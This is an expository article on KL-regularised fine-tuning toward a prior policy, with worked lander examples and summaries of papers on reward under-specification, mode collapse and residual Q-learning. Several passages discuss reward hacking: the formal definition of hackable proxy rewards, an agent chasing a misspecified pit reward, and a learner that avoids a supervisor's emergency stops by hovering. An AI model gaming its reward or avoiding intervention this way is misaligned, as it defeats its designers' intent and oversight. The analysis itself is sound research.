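# KL-regularised fine-tuning toward a prior policy when the reward leaves part of the task unspecified

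## Background: rewards that leave part of the task open

KL-regularised fine-tuning is a method for improving a system that already does something useful. A designer takes a fixed policy, learned earlier from human examples or in simulation, and trains a new one with a reward for doing the task and a penalty for departing from the old policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use this method to tune language models on human judgements, and researchers apply it to game-playing agents, simulated drivers and robots. People usually explain the penalty as a way to keep the new system from drifting. It also lets the old policy determine much of the behaviour that the reward leaves open, which matters most when the reward covers only part of what the designer wants.

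### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. For example, the task might be to land a simulated spacecraft on a landing pad. The craft's state at each moment includes its height, position, speed and tilt. The learner picks an action, such as firing an engine or letting the craft fall, and the simulator computes the next state. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

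After every action the learner receives a number called the reward. The return of a flight is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the factor γ is slightly below 1. The value of a policy is its average return over many flights, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise that value. The same terms apply to a language model, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward often comes only once, for the finished reply.

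Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study a supervisor whose only control is an emergency stop. In their lander example, the supervisor presses it only when the craft comes down too fast near the ground. The reward is −1 for a stop and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a flight that ends in a stop after 100 steps has a return of about −0.37. Landing softly and hovering forever both have a return of 0, because neither triggers the stop.

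No flight can score above 0, so both behaviours are optimal, and so is any policy that lands on some flights and hovers on the rest. An algorithm that maximises value compares policies only by their value, so it does not favour landing over hovering. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the general point for language models that plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the top-scoring outputs. If several outputs tie, the objective does not determine how to divide the probability among them. More data from the same supervisor would not help, because both behaviours would still score 0.

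The learner's final behaviour then depends on where it started and what it happened to try. Chance may well favour hovering, because a half-trained learner's random mistakes sometimes cause a stop near the ground but never high above it. In simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, a learner trained only to avoid stops ended up staying away from the ground.

### Incomplete rewards and wrong ones

The lander's reward is under-specified because it gives equal scores to behaviours of very different quality, although what it does specify is correct. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give another example in *Asking Smarter Questions*. A person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee takes care to keep it away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close the arm comes to people. A reward based only on the reliable part of these demonstrations would penalise passing over the laptop, but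 would give the same score whether the arm stayed well clear of a bystander or nearly hit them. In that paper, the robot works out which features the demonstrations neglected, then asks the teacher to choose between pairs of movements that differ in those features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. A KL penalty relies instead on an existing policy and needs no further answers from the teacher.

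A misspecified reward, by contrast, ranks some worse behaviour above a better one. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, gives an example in a small simulated world with pits the agent should avoid. A reward of +20 for falling into a pit makes falling in the optimal policy, and the learning algorithm found that policy in all ten runs. With a reward of only +5, below the threshold of about 7.8 at which falling in becomes optimal, agents still went for the pit because they had not finished learning, so this behaviour alone does not show that the reward is at fault.

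*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the distinction by comparing a proxy reward, the one the designer wrote down, with the true reward. The pair is "hackable" if the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. The proxy is a "simplification" if it ties at least one pair of policies that the true reward ranks differently, but otherwise preserves the true reward's ranking, including its ties.

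Their cleaning robot shows how small the difference can be between a reward that only omits detail and one that is misspecified. The robot earns one point for each room it cleans. If a clean attic is truly worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, this reward omits detail but reverses no preference, because any set of rooms that is worth more contains at least as many rooms. If a clean kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is misspecified, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns two points for a true worth of 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen earns one point for a true worth of 3.

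The distinction is even less clear when policies can act randomly. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomising policies, any two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. In the earlier example where the kitchen is worth 2, a robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten, averages 1.1 points and a true worth of 1.15. It outscores a robot that cleans only the kitchen, which gets 1 point but has a true worth of 2. The lander's stop signal has the same flaw, because a craft that lands softly 99 times in 100 and too fast once scores below a craft that hovers forever.

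Taken strictly, then, almost every incomplete reward is also misspecified somewhere. For choosing a policy, it is more useful to check only whether the behaviour the designer wants is among the best-scoring ones. The soft landing meets this test, since nothing scores above 0, but avoiding the +20 pit does not. Extra information can therefore pick out the landing from a tie without giving up any reward, whereas keeping the agent out of the pit means accepting a lower reward.

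### Measuring the distance from a prior policy

The extra information comes from the prior policy, written π0, which stays fixed while the learner changes. Papers also call it the reference, base or anchor policy. In a given state, the KL divergence of the learner from the prior is

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / π0(a)],

where the sum runs over the actions a. For each action one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages these log-ratios using the learner's own probabilities as weights.

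Suppose that at some height the lander can descend, drift or climb. The prior imitates mediocre pilots, who mostly head for the pad but often come in too fast. The learner now tends to climb away.

| Action | Prior π0 | Learner π | ln(π/π0) | π · ln(π/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.099 | −0.220 |
| Drift | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.805 |

The last column adds up to 0.585. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The total is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

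The KL divergence is not symmetric, although it is often described as a distance. Swapping the two columns, so that the prior's probabilities do the weighting, gives 0.498. The order matters because the average is weighted only by the first policy's probabilities. An action that the learner takes often and the prior rarely takes adds a lot to the divergence, while dropping one of the prior's usual actions adds little. A learner that always descends has dropped two of the prior's three options, yet its divergence is only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, compared with ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, for one that always climbs.

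The asymmetry becomes extreme as a prior probability approaches zero. If we keep the learner as in the table but cut the prior's probability of climbing to one in a thousand, and give the difference to drifting, KL(π ‖ π0) rises from 0.585 to 2.80. At one in a million it is 6.26, and at zero it is infinite, even if climbing is sensible. KL(π0 ‖ π) is only 0.77 at zero. A penalty based on KL(π ‖ π0) therefore rules out anything to which the prior gives zero probability, while the penalty for things the prior makes rare can be large but remains finite.

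### The objective

The learner's task is now to choose the policy π that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

The second term is the KL penalty, which subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence. The designer chooses the coefficient β, which is positive. In a task with many steps, the objective sums both the reward and the divergence over the steps, with the same discount.

The KL penalty can break the earlier tie between landing and hovering. Suppose β is 0.1 and a policy that lands softly differs from the prior mainly by braking a little earlier, with an average divergence of 0.02 nats per step. The climbing policy in the table diverges by 0.585 nats per step. Neither triggers a stop, so their rewards are equal, but the penalty per step is 0.002 for landing and 0.0585 for climbing. The regularised objective therefore favours landing, as it would at any β above zero.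 This preference comes entirely from the imitated pilots, since the supervisor never expressed one.

The penalty can lower reward even here. The prior sometimes comes in too fast, so the learner must depart from it to avoid stops, and if β is high enough, the best policy stays close to the prior and incurs some stops. Korbak and colleagues observe that staying near π0 almost always means giving up some reward. The problem of balancing reward against the penalty has an exact solution, in which each option's prior probability grows or shrinks according to its reward.

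Formally, π0 can be any policy whose probabilities we can compute, provided it gives nonzero probability to the actions the task needs. In robotics it often comes from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did in each state. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) allows priors from reinforcement learning on an earlier task as well as from imitation. For a language model, π0 is usually the model before reward training.

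*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work on two other choices of prior. The first is the uniform policy, which gives all actions the same probability and contains no information about the task. The learner's KL divergence from it equals a constant minus the learner's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. A KL penalty toward the uniform policy is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random. The second is the learner's own previous version. This prior changes with the learner, so the penalty limits the size of each update but does not tie the final policy to any fixed source of information.

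### Where the objective came from

Wang and colleagues trace the objective to KL control, a branch of control theory, and to Todorov's 2006 paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. The paper starts from a system that moves at random among a set of states when left alone. A controller can rescale the probabilities of the next state freely, except that it cannot make a move that is impossible without control. Its cost is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. Todorov chose this cost because it makes the equation for the best achievable value, which is normally nonlinear, linear after a change of variable. The prior was the system's own uncontrolled motion rather than a policy learned from data.

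Jaques and colleagues took that step in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They trained a neural network on existing melodies, kept a frozen copy as the prior policy, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. Earlier projects had also started reinforcement learning from a network trained on data, but they let the new training overwrite what the network had learned. Jaques and colleagues instead penalised divergence from the frozen copy throughout training, because they trusted neither the rules nor the data as a full account of good music. Their formula divides the reward by a constant c, whereas the objective above multiplies the divergence by β, but the trade-off is the same. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to a reward learned from people. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a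 text, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for a version of the language model GPT-2. The paper lists several purposes for the penalty, including acting as an entropy bonus and keeping the policy within the range of texts on which the learned reward is valid. In the style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because Ziegler and colleagues asked the labellers to judge style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

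## How the penalty reshapes a single choice

The trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution when the learner makes only one choice. Here, that choice is a whole flight of the lander, which can end in landing, hovering or crashing. The prior policy, which imitates mediocre pilots, gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The supervisor's feedback is 0 for landing or hovering and −1 for crashing. Writing one reply to a prompt is the same kind of problem for a language model, but with many more possible outcomes. Tasks with several decisions in a row build on this solution but need an extra step.

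### Deriving the optimum

Write r(y) for the reward of outcome y. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π0(y)].

Both sums use π(y) as the weight, so we can merge them and take −β outside:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y)·{ln[π(y)/π0(y)] − r(y)/β}.

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the part in braces is a single log-ratio, of π(y) to π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β). The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

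π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting Z·π*(y) back into the log-ratio gives

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls this solution classical and lists several older learning algorithms that rest on it. The identity also ranks all the other policies. If training stops early, or if no setting of the network reproduces π* exactly, the better of two policies is the one with the smaller divergence from π*. (The penalty itself still measures divergence from π0.)

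For the lander at β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for landing and hovering and exp(−2), or 0.135, for crashing. Multiplying each prior probability by its factor gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.054, which sum to Z = 0.654. Dividing each product by Z gives the third row below.

| | Land | Hover | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior π0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Optimum at β = 5 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
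| Limit as β goes to 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

The best policy at β = 0.5 still crashes on one flight in twelve. Here is how it compares with some alternatives at the same β.

| Policy (land, hover, crash) | Expected reward | KL from prior | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum (0.76, 0.15, 0.08) | −0.083 | 0.259 | −0.212 |
| Prior with crashes removed (0.83, 0.17, 0) | 0 | 0.511 | −0.255 |
| Always land (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.693 | −0.347 |
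| Prior unchanged (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 |
| Land or hover equally (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.805 | −0.402 |

Shifting probability from crashing to the other outcomes increases the reward at a constant rate, but it increases the penalty at a rate that grows without limit as the crash probability nears zero. The optimum is where the two rates are equal. Removing the last crashes would therefore increase the penalty more than the reward. In the last row, a policy that never crashes but hovers half the time scores slightly worse than the unchanged prior.

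### Equal rewards keep the prior's odds

Dividing the probability of one outcome by that of another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

The odds of landing against crashing start at 1.25 to 1 in the prior, and at β = 0.5 the reward difference multiplies them by 7.4, to about 9.2 to 1. Landing and hovering have the same reward, so their factor is exp(0) = 1, and the odds between them stay at 5 to 1 in every row of the first table. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state the general rule that any two outputs with equal reward keep their prior odds at every value of β.

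In this sense, the prior supplies what the feedback lacks. The supervisor determines how much the probability of crashing falls, and the pilots' habits alone determine how the remaining probability is split between landing and hovering. The penalty does not correct that split. Hovering is useless, but it still makes up a sixth of the flights that do not crash, as it did for the pilots, because neither the reward nor the penalty discourages it more than the prior already did. If the pilots had hovered more often than they landed, the learner would too.

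With only an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a uniform prior, the probabilities of landing, hovering and crashing tend to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as β shrinks. This also removes the crashes, but it doesn't favour landing over hovering. Designers sometimes combine the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to π0 raised to the power β/(β + η), times exp(r/(β + η)), where η is the coefficient on the entropy bonus. If the two coefficients are equal, the power is one half, and the odds of landing against hovering drop from 5 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. Adding an entropy bonus to encourage exploration therefore weakens the effect of the task information in the prior.

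Letting β shrink toward 0 gives a different result from setting it to 0. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies language models whose outputs a checker marks as valid or invalid. When β is 0, all distributions over valid outputs are equally good. As β approaches 0, the optimum approaches the prior with the invalid outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. This distribution has the smallest divergence from the prior of any that produces only valid outputs, so even a tiny penalty favours it over the others.

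A very small penalty barely breaks the tie, though. At β = 0.001, the lander that keeps the 5-to-1 split beats the one that hovers half the time by only 0.0003 units of reward. A learner working from noisy samples may not detect a difference that small.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here π0 is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the updated distribution.

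To turn rewards into probabilities, the paper's appendix assumes that rewards are never above zero, which is true for the lander. Suppose a supervisor approves every landing and every hovering flight, but approves a crash with probability 0.135. If we learn only that the supervisor approved a flight, the probability that it crashed falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.135 / 0.654, or 0.083, which is the probability the optimal policy gives a crash at β = 0.5. The total Z, here 0.654, is the probability that the supervisor approves a flight drawn from the prior. Approval is equally likely after landing and after hovering, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at 5 to 1.

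In the same example, we can sample from the optimum without training anything. If we fly the prior policy, keep every landing and hover, and keep each crash with probability 0.135, the remaining flights follow π* exactly. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering, in which a system discards unacceptable outputs and tries again, as the simplest method of this sort. It discards about a third of the flights here, and far more when good outcomes are rare under the prior.

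Training with a KL penalty instead corresponds to variational inference, a standard technique that searches a manageable family of distributions for one close to the posterior. Dividing the objective by β gives a lower bound on ln Z, the log-probability of approval, and the gap between the two is KL(π ‖ π*). Korbak and colleagues conclude that it helps to ask whether a system failed because the designer chose the wrong target or because training did not reach the right one. Hovering on a sixth of the surviving flights is a fault in the target, so better training would reproduce it more faithfully.

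Without the penalty, all the probability goes to the top-scoring text or texts, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. Perfect exploration would not help, because the learner would only find that text sooner. A perfect reward would not help either, because even if the top-scoring text really is the best one, people do not want a language model that can write nothing else. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work that found less fluent and less varied output in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They also note that a related method, which minimises a divergence from a target but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. From this they conclude that the penalised method works because it matches the target distribution, and that reward maximisation is incidental.

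That conclusion is more convincing for a model that writes one text than for a system that interacts with its surroundings. A model that writes one text controls the whole outcome, so any distribution over outcomes is a possible policy. When a model queries a search engine or talks with a person, the search engine or person determines part of the outcome. The lander has the same problem when there is wind. Learning that the supervisor approved a flight makes both calm air and careful piloting more probable, but the learner can copy only the piloting.

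We can still apply the formula to each decision separately, given the situation at that moment. But the objection that the policy collapses to a single action is then weaker, because a pilot who knows the best action should take it every time, and a designer who wants variety could reward it directly instead of relying on old data to provide it.

The objection is weaker when the reward is under-specified, because the prior is then the only guide to which of the tied outcomes is better. Still, someone who trusted the prior on this point would land every time instead of hovering on one in six safe flights. The objective does not favour always landing, because that would increase the divergence from the prior without increasing the reward.

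### Collapse with the penalty in place

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it often fails to, even when training works perfectly, because the optimum is concentrated on a few outputs. This is partly because the formula is exponential in the reward. If two answers are equally likely under the prior and differ in reward by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the optimum makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

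A checker for mathematics problems typically gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, so all correct answers earn the same reward. If the prior strongly favours one correct solution, so does the optimal policy, and lowering β doesn't make the rarer ones any more likely relative to it. A rare answer can overtake a common one only if its reward is higher. In one of the paper's simulations, two good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the prior made the first about 6.7 times as likely. The formula predicts that the second becomes more likely than the first when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

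*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse if the prior gives every outcome some probability. This sounds like the opposite of GX-Chen and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible because the proof shows only that no outcome's probability reaches zero. A probability of one in 10^43 meets that condition, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues require all high-reward outputs to be likely.

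In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, was trained to answer either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. When two answers earn equal reward, the optimal policy keeps the starting model's odds between them. This explains the preference for 1 better than the collapse to a single answer. Unless the starting odds were already extreme, something in the training must have pushed the model further.

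In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) blame that further push for the loss of variety. They think the right target is the prior with wrong answers removed and the relative odds of the rest unchanged, and that the problem lies in how training approaches it. KL divergence is asymmetric, and minimising KL(π ‖ π*) penalises a model only weakly for missing some of the common outputs of the target π*. A network that cannot match the target exactly may therefore settle on a few good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that this matters only for inflexible models, since a flexible enough one can match the target under either direction of the divergence.

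Dymetman, a co-author of the paper by Kruszewski and colleagues, illustrates the problem with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and stays close to the prior's odds among valid answers. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective. Neither policy is the optimum, but choosing between them by this objective would then mean losing nearly all the variety in the outputs to gain five percentage points of validity.

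The equal-reward rule still holds when the penalty is reversed to KL(π0 ‖ π). For the lander at β = 0.5, the optimum becomes roughly 0.71, 0.14 and 0.15, with landing and hovering still in a 5 to 1 ratio. The reversed penalty does weaken the effect of reward gaps. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that under this penalty, the combined share of all but the best-rewarded strategy is at most proportional to β. The policy still concentrates as β shrinks, but far less abruptly than under the original penalty's exponential weighting.

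### Repairs that override the prior's odds

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for what counts as a good output. It then picks a good output z that the prior makes likely, and gives every other good output y the reward

r(z) + β·ln[π0(z)/π0(y)].

The added term is larger for outputs that are less likely under the prior, by exactly enough to cancel the prior's odds, so all good outputs are equally probable at the optimum. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave the two answers about equally often while still learning the required format. In another test, a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on open-ended questions and scored with a reward model not used in training. The two versions of MARA scored 1.45 and 1.60, against 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms. They also did better on most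 measures of variety, though not on one based on differences in meaning.

Other fixes change the reward or the prior. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. Adding a KL penalty pulls these probabilities partway back toward the prior. *SAGE* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and reshapes the prior to favour correct lines of reasoning that the original model made unlikely.

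Evening out the odds makes sense for mathematics, because a rare correct proof is as correct as a common one, but it would be a mistake for the lander. With landing as z, MARA raises the reward for hovering from 0 to 0.80 at β = 0.5, and the optimum becomes 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. The craft would hover as often as it landed, because the method treats outcomes that the supervisor scored equally as equally good.

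## Why the prior's log-probabilities act as a hidden reward

A real flight involves hundreds of decisions, and in wind the learner cannot simply reweight landings, hovers and crashes. The KL penalty still amounts to a second reward, computed from the prior's probabilities, plus an entropy bonus. If the prior policy was already good at pursuing some goal, the second reward stands in for that goal.

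### Splitting the penalty in two

Over many steps, the learner maximises the average discounted sum of

r(s,a) − β·ln[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)] = r(s,a) + β·ln π0(a|s) − β·ln π(a|s).

The average of −ln π(a|s) over the learner's own actions is the learner's entropy in state s. The penalty therefore adds two terms to the reward: β·ln π0 for each action and an entropy bonus with coefficient β. Pronovost and colleagues use this expansion to turn a penalised problem into an ordinary entropy-bonus problem that existing algorithms can solve.

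In the earlier table, the prior descends with probability 0.6, drifts with 0.3 and climbs with 0.1. At β = 0.1 the added rewards are −0.05, −0.12 and −0.23, so a climb receives 0.18 less reward than a descent, although the supervisor is indifferent between them. The learner that climbs half the time has an average log-prior of −1.61 and an entropy of 1.03. Before rounding, these sum to −0.585, which is minus the KL divergence in that table.

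The log-prior alone would be a poor reward because it is highest for a policy that always takes the prior's most common action and steers toward states where the prior is nearly certain. The entropy bonus corrects this. Together the two terms make up the KL penalty, so with no new reward the best policy is the prior itself.

The bonus has to include the entropy of later steps as well as the current one, and small errors in computing it can matter. Wang and colleagues tested this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PPO scored 4,994 on average when each step's entropy was counted once. With the same coefficient but the current step's entropy counted twice, it scored −115. The gap was much smaller on two other simulated robots.

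### From log-probabilities to a reward

Suppose the prior policy is the best one for some unknown reward r0, with an entropy bonus of weight α. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the standard equations for such a policy:

Q0(s,a) = r0(s,a) + γ·E[V0(s′)]

V0(s) = α·ln Σ exp(Q0(s,a)/α)

π0(a|s) = exp([Q0(s,a) − V0(s)]/α)

The soft Q-function Q0 is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of the state s′ it leads to, where E averages over chance events such as wind. The soft value V0 is the highest total of reward and entropy bonus obtainable from a state. It is called "soft" because its formula is a smoothed maximum, which approaches the largest Q0 as α shrinks. The policy that achieves V0, called soft-optimal, makes better actions exponentially more likely but gives every action a nonzero probability.

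Taking the logarithm of the third equation and substituting the first gives

α·ln π0(a|s) = Q0(s,a) − V0(s) = r0(s,a) + γ·E[V0(s′)] − V0(s).

The scaled log-probability is thus the unknown reward plus a difference between two state values. That difference does not affect which policy is best. Over a flight, the first step contributes γV0(s1) − V0(s0), and the second, discounted by γ, contributes γ²V0(s2) − γV0(s1). The V0(s1) terms cancel, as do all later pairs, leaving only −V0(s0). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. Adding β·ln π0 to the reward therefore gives the same ranking of policies as adding (β/α)·r0.

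To see the cancellation in a small example, let α and γ be 1, ignore the wind, and let r0 be 2 for a soft landing and 0 otherwise. The pilot first chooses to approach the pad or stay high, and after approaching, chooses to brake or drop.

| Flight | Total r0 | ln π0, first choice | ln π0, second choice | Total ln π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, brake | 2 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Approach, drop | 0 | −0.11 | −2.13 | −2.24 |
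| Stay high | 0 | −2.24 | none | −2.24 |

In every row, the total log-probability is lower than the total reward by 2.24, which is V0 at the start. This difference is constant only for totals. Approaching and staying high both earn zero reward at the first step, but their log-probabilities differ by 2.13 because only approaching makes a landing possible. A learner that receives ln π0 as a reward therefore gets credit for a good approach immediately.

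Suppose a supervisor now gives −1 for dropping, and β is 0.5. The hidden reward is halved, so with the supervisor's penalty included, landing is worth 1, staying high 0 and dropping −1. With an entropy weight of 0.5, the best policy lands with probability 0.87, stays high with 0.12 and drops with 0.02. Multiplying the prior's probabilities for the three flights by exp(r/β), as for a single choice, gives the same answer. Lowering β reduces the weights of the hidden reward and the entropy bonus in the same proportion, so outcomes with equal new reward keep their prior odds.

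### Learning without knowing the old reward

A designer who knew r0 could simply add it to the new reward and train on the sum. One way to find it is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, avoid this step, because practical versions must learn a reward and a policy together and can perform worse than plain imitation. Their method learns only the difference

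Q_R = Q̂ − (β/α)·Q0,

where Q̂ is the soft Q-function for the combined reward. Subtracting one Bellman equation (the rule that defines an action's value through the next state's) from the other removes r0. The next state's value still involves Q0, but (β/α)·Q0 equals β·ln π0 + (β/α)·V0. Since V0 is the same for every action, it comes out of the sum and cancels. If the new policy's entropy weight is also β, what remains is

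Q_R(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[β·ln Σ π0(a′|s′)·exp(Q_R(s′,a′)/β)],

and the best policy is proportional to π0(a|s)·exp(Q_R(s,a)/β).

This is the single-choice formula with Q_R in place of r. The expression inside the brackets is β·ln Z for the next state, which is the best score obtainable from there after subtracting the penalty. An action's Q_R thus combines its immediate new reward with the score obtainable afterwards. Because E averages over the wind, the solution changes the piloting but not the wind's probabilities.

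The method needs the prior's probabilities, the new reward, and either experience or a simulator, but not r0, Q0 or α. In the original notation, the weight on the old reward appears only multiplied by α, so Li and colleagues tune the product, which is β here, as a single number. But a designer who does not know α cannot tell how heavily the old goal is weighted relative to the new one, since that weight is β/α.

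Because only probabilities enter the equation, the prior can be a network trained to imitate a demonstrator. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming the demonstrator is soft-optimal, which allows for mistakes as long as worse ones are rarer. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that training a language model to predict an expert's tokens maximises the same objective as IQ-Learn, a method that fits a soft Q-function to demonstrations. The proof relies on the same cancellation of state values.

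Testing whether the old goal survives requires knowing that goal, so Li and colleagues first trained agents on a known reward, then withheld it from their method. They also made imitation priors by training a second set of agents to copy the first. In their highway task, the new reward favours the rightmost lane, and a lane score of 1 means the car was always in that lane. In their parking task, the new reward penalises touching the boundaries of the parking spaces.

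| Task and prior | Success at old task, before → after | New requirement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on reward | 97.2% → 97.2% | Lane score 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Highway, imitation | 96.0% → 93.0% | Lane score 0.50 → 0.99 |
| Parking, trained on reward | 99.1% → 98.7% | No contact 57.6% → 96.1% |
| Parking, imitation | 70.9% → 83.6% | No contact 11.3% → 66.1% |

The priors trained on reward kept nearly all their skill. The parking imitator improved at the old task, but Li and colleagues attribute part of this to the new reward, which confines the car to the space it is meant to enter. The agents it copied had also learned with an entropy bonus, which made the assumption of soft-optimality close to true by construction, and this is not guaranteed with human demonstrators.

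Two other ways of using a prior did worse than residual Q-learning on the parking task. The first penalised the learner for departing from the prior at each update but left the log-prior out of its estimates of future reward. The resulting policy parked less reliably than the prior and touched the boundaries far more often than the residual Q-learning policy. The second included the whole KL penalty in the reward and trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, but it failed to learn to park. Li and colleagues conclude that staying close to the prior does not ensure that the learner still does the old task.

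Their follow-up test suggests a different explanation. They added the weighted log-prior directly to the reward, which they prove gives a problem equivalent to residual Q-learning, and soft actor-critic failed again. Residual Q-learning reached the same target, so the trouble was in reaching it, not in the target itself. Residual Q-learning uses the exact log-prior at the next state, whereas a standard algorithm has to learn it as part of its value estimate, which probably makes the problem harder.

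Later work applies the same equivalence in other settings. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds the log-prior to the new reward during planning to adapt a policy without retraining it. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) infers the new reward from human interventions.

### Two coefficients instead of one

*Residual Policy Gradient* extends the method to algorithms such as PPO and explains what it implies for the ordinary KL penalty. The penalised objective is exactly equivalent to training on r0 + r with an entropy bonus when the prior is soft-optimal for r0, β equals the prior's entropy weight α, and the designer wants the two rewards to count equally. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty therefore not only prevents drift but also trades off the old task against the new one in units of reward.

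They also doubt that the conditions hold in practice. A trained prior may be neither optimal nor soft-optimal, its α may be unknown, and the new policy need not be as random as the old one. They therefore give the log-prior and the entropy separate coefficients:

r(s,a) + β·ln π0(a|s) − τ·ln π(a|s).

Setting τ equal to β restores the KL penalty, and a larger τ adds the extra entropy bonus that flattens the prior's odds. For a single choice, the optimum is proportional to π0^(β/τ)·exp(r/τ), so a τ smaller than β sharpens the prior's preferences.

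This can reduce the lander's unwanted hovering. In the single-choice example, with β at 0.5 and τ at 0.25, the odds of landing against hovering rise from 5:1 to 25:1. Hovering falls from 15% of flights to 4%, and crashes fall from 8% to 1%. The change suits a designer who trusts the prior's ranking of the tied outcomes more than its frequencies.

Wang and colleagues compared the two forms on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each prior had learned to run or hop forward. The new reward penalised the angle of HalfCheetah's hind leg, rewarded the one-legged Hopper for height, and rewarded the four-legged Ant for moving sideways. The table shows the sum of the old and new rewards.

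| Policy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, unchanged | 5,357 | 5,134 | 4,875 |
| Trained on new reward only | −1,314 | 3,715 | 4,341 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 5,419 | 3,864 | 4,019 |
| PPO with separate coefficients | 5,488 | 4,401 | 5,568 |
| Trained on both rewards | 5,556 | 5,143 | 6,185 |

Separate coefficients gave the higher score on all three, though the gap on HalfCheetah was smaller than the spread between runs. On Hopper, both fine-tuned policies did worse than the prior they started from.

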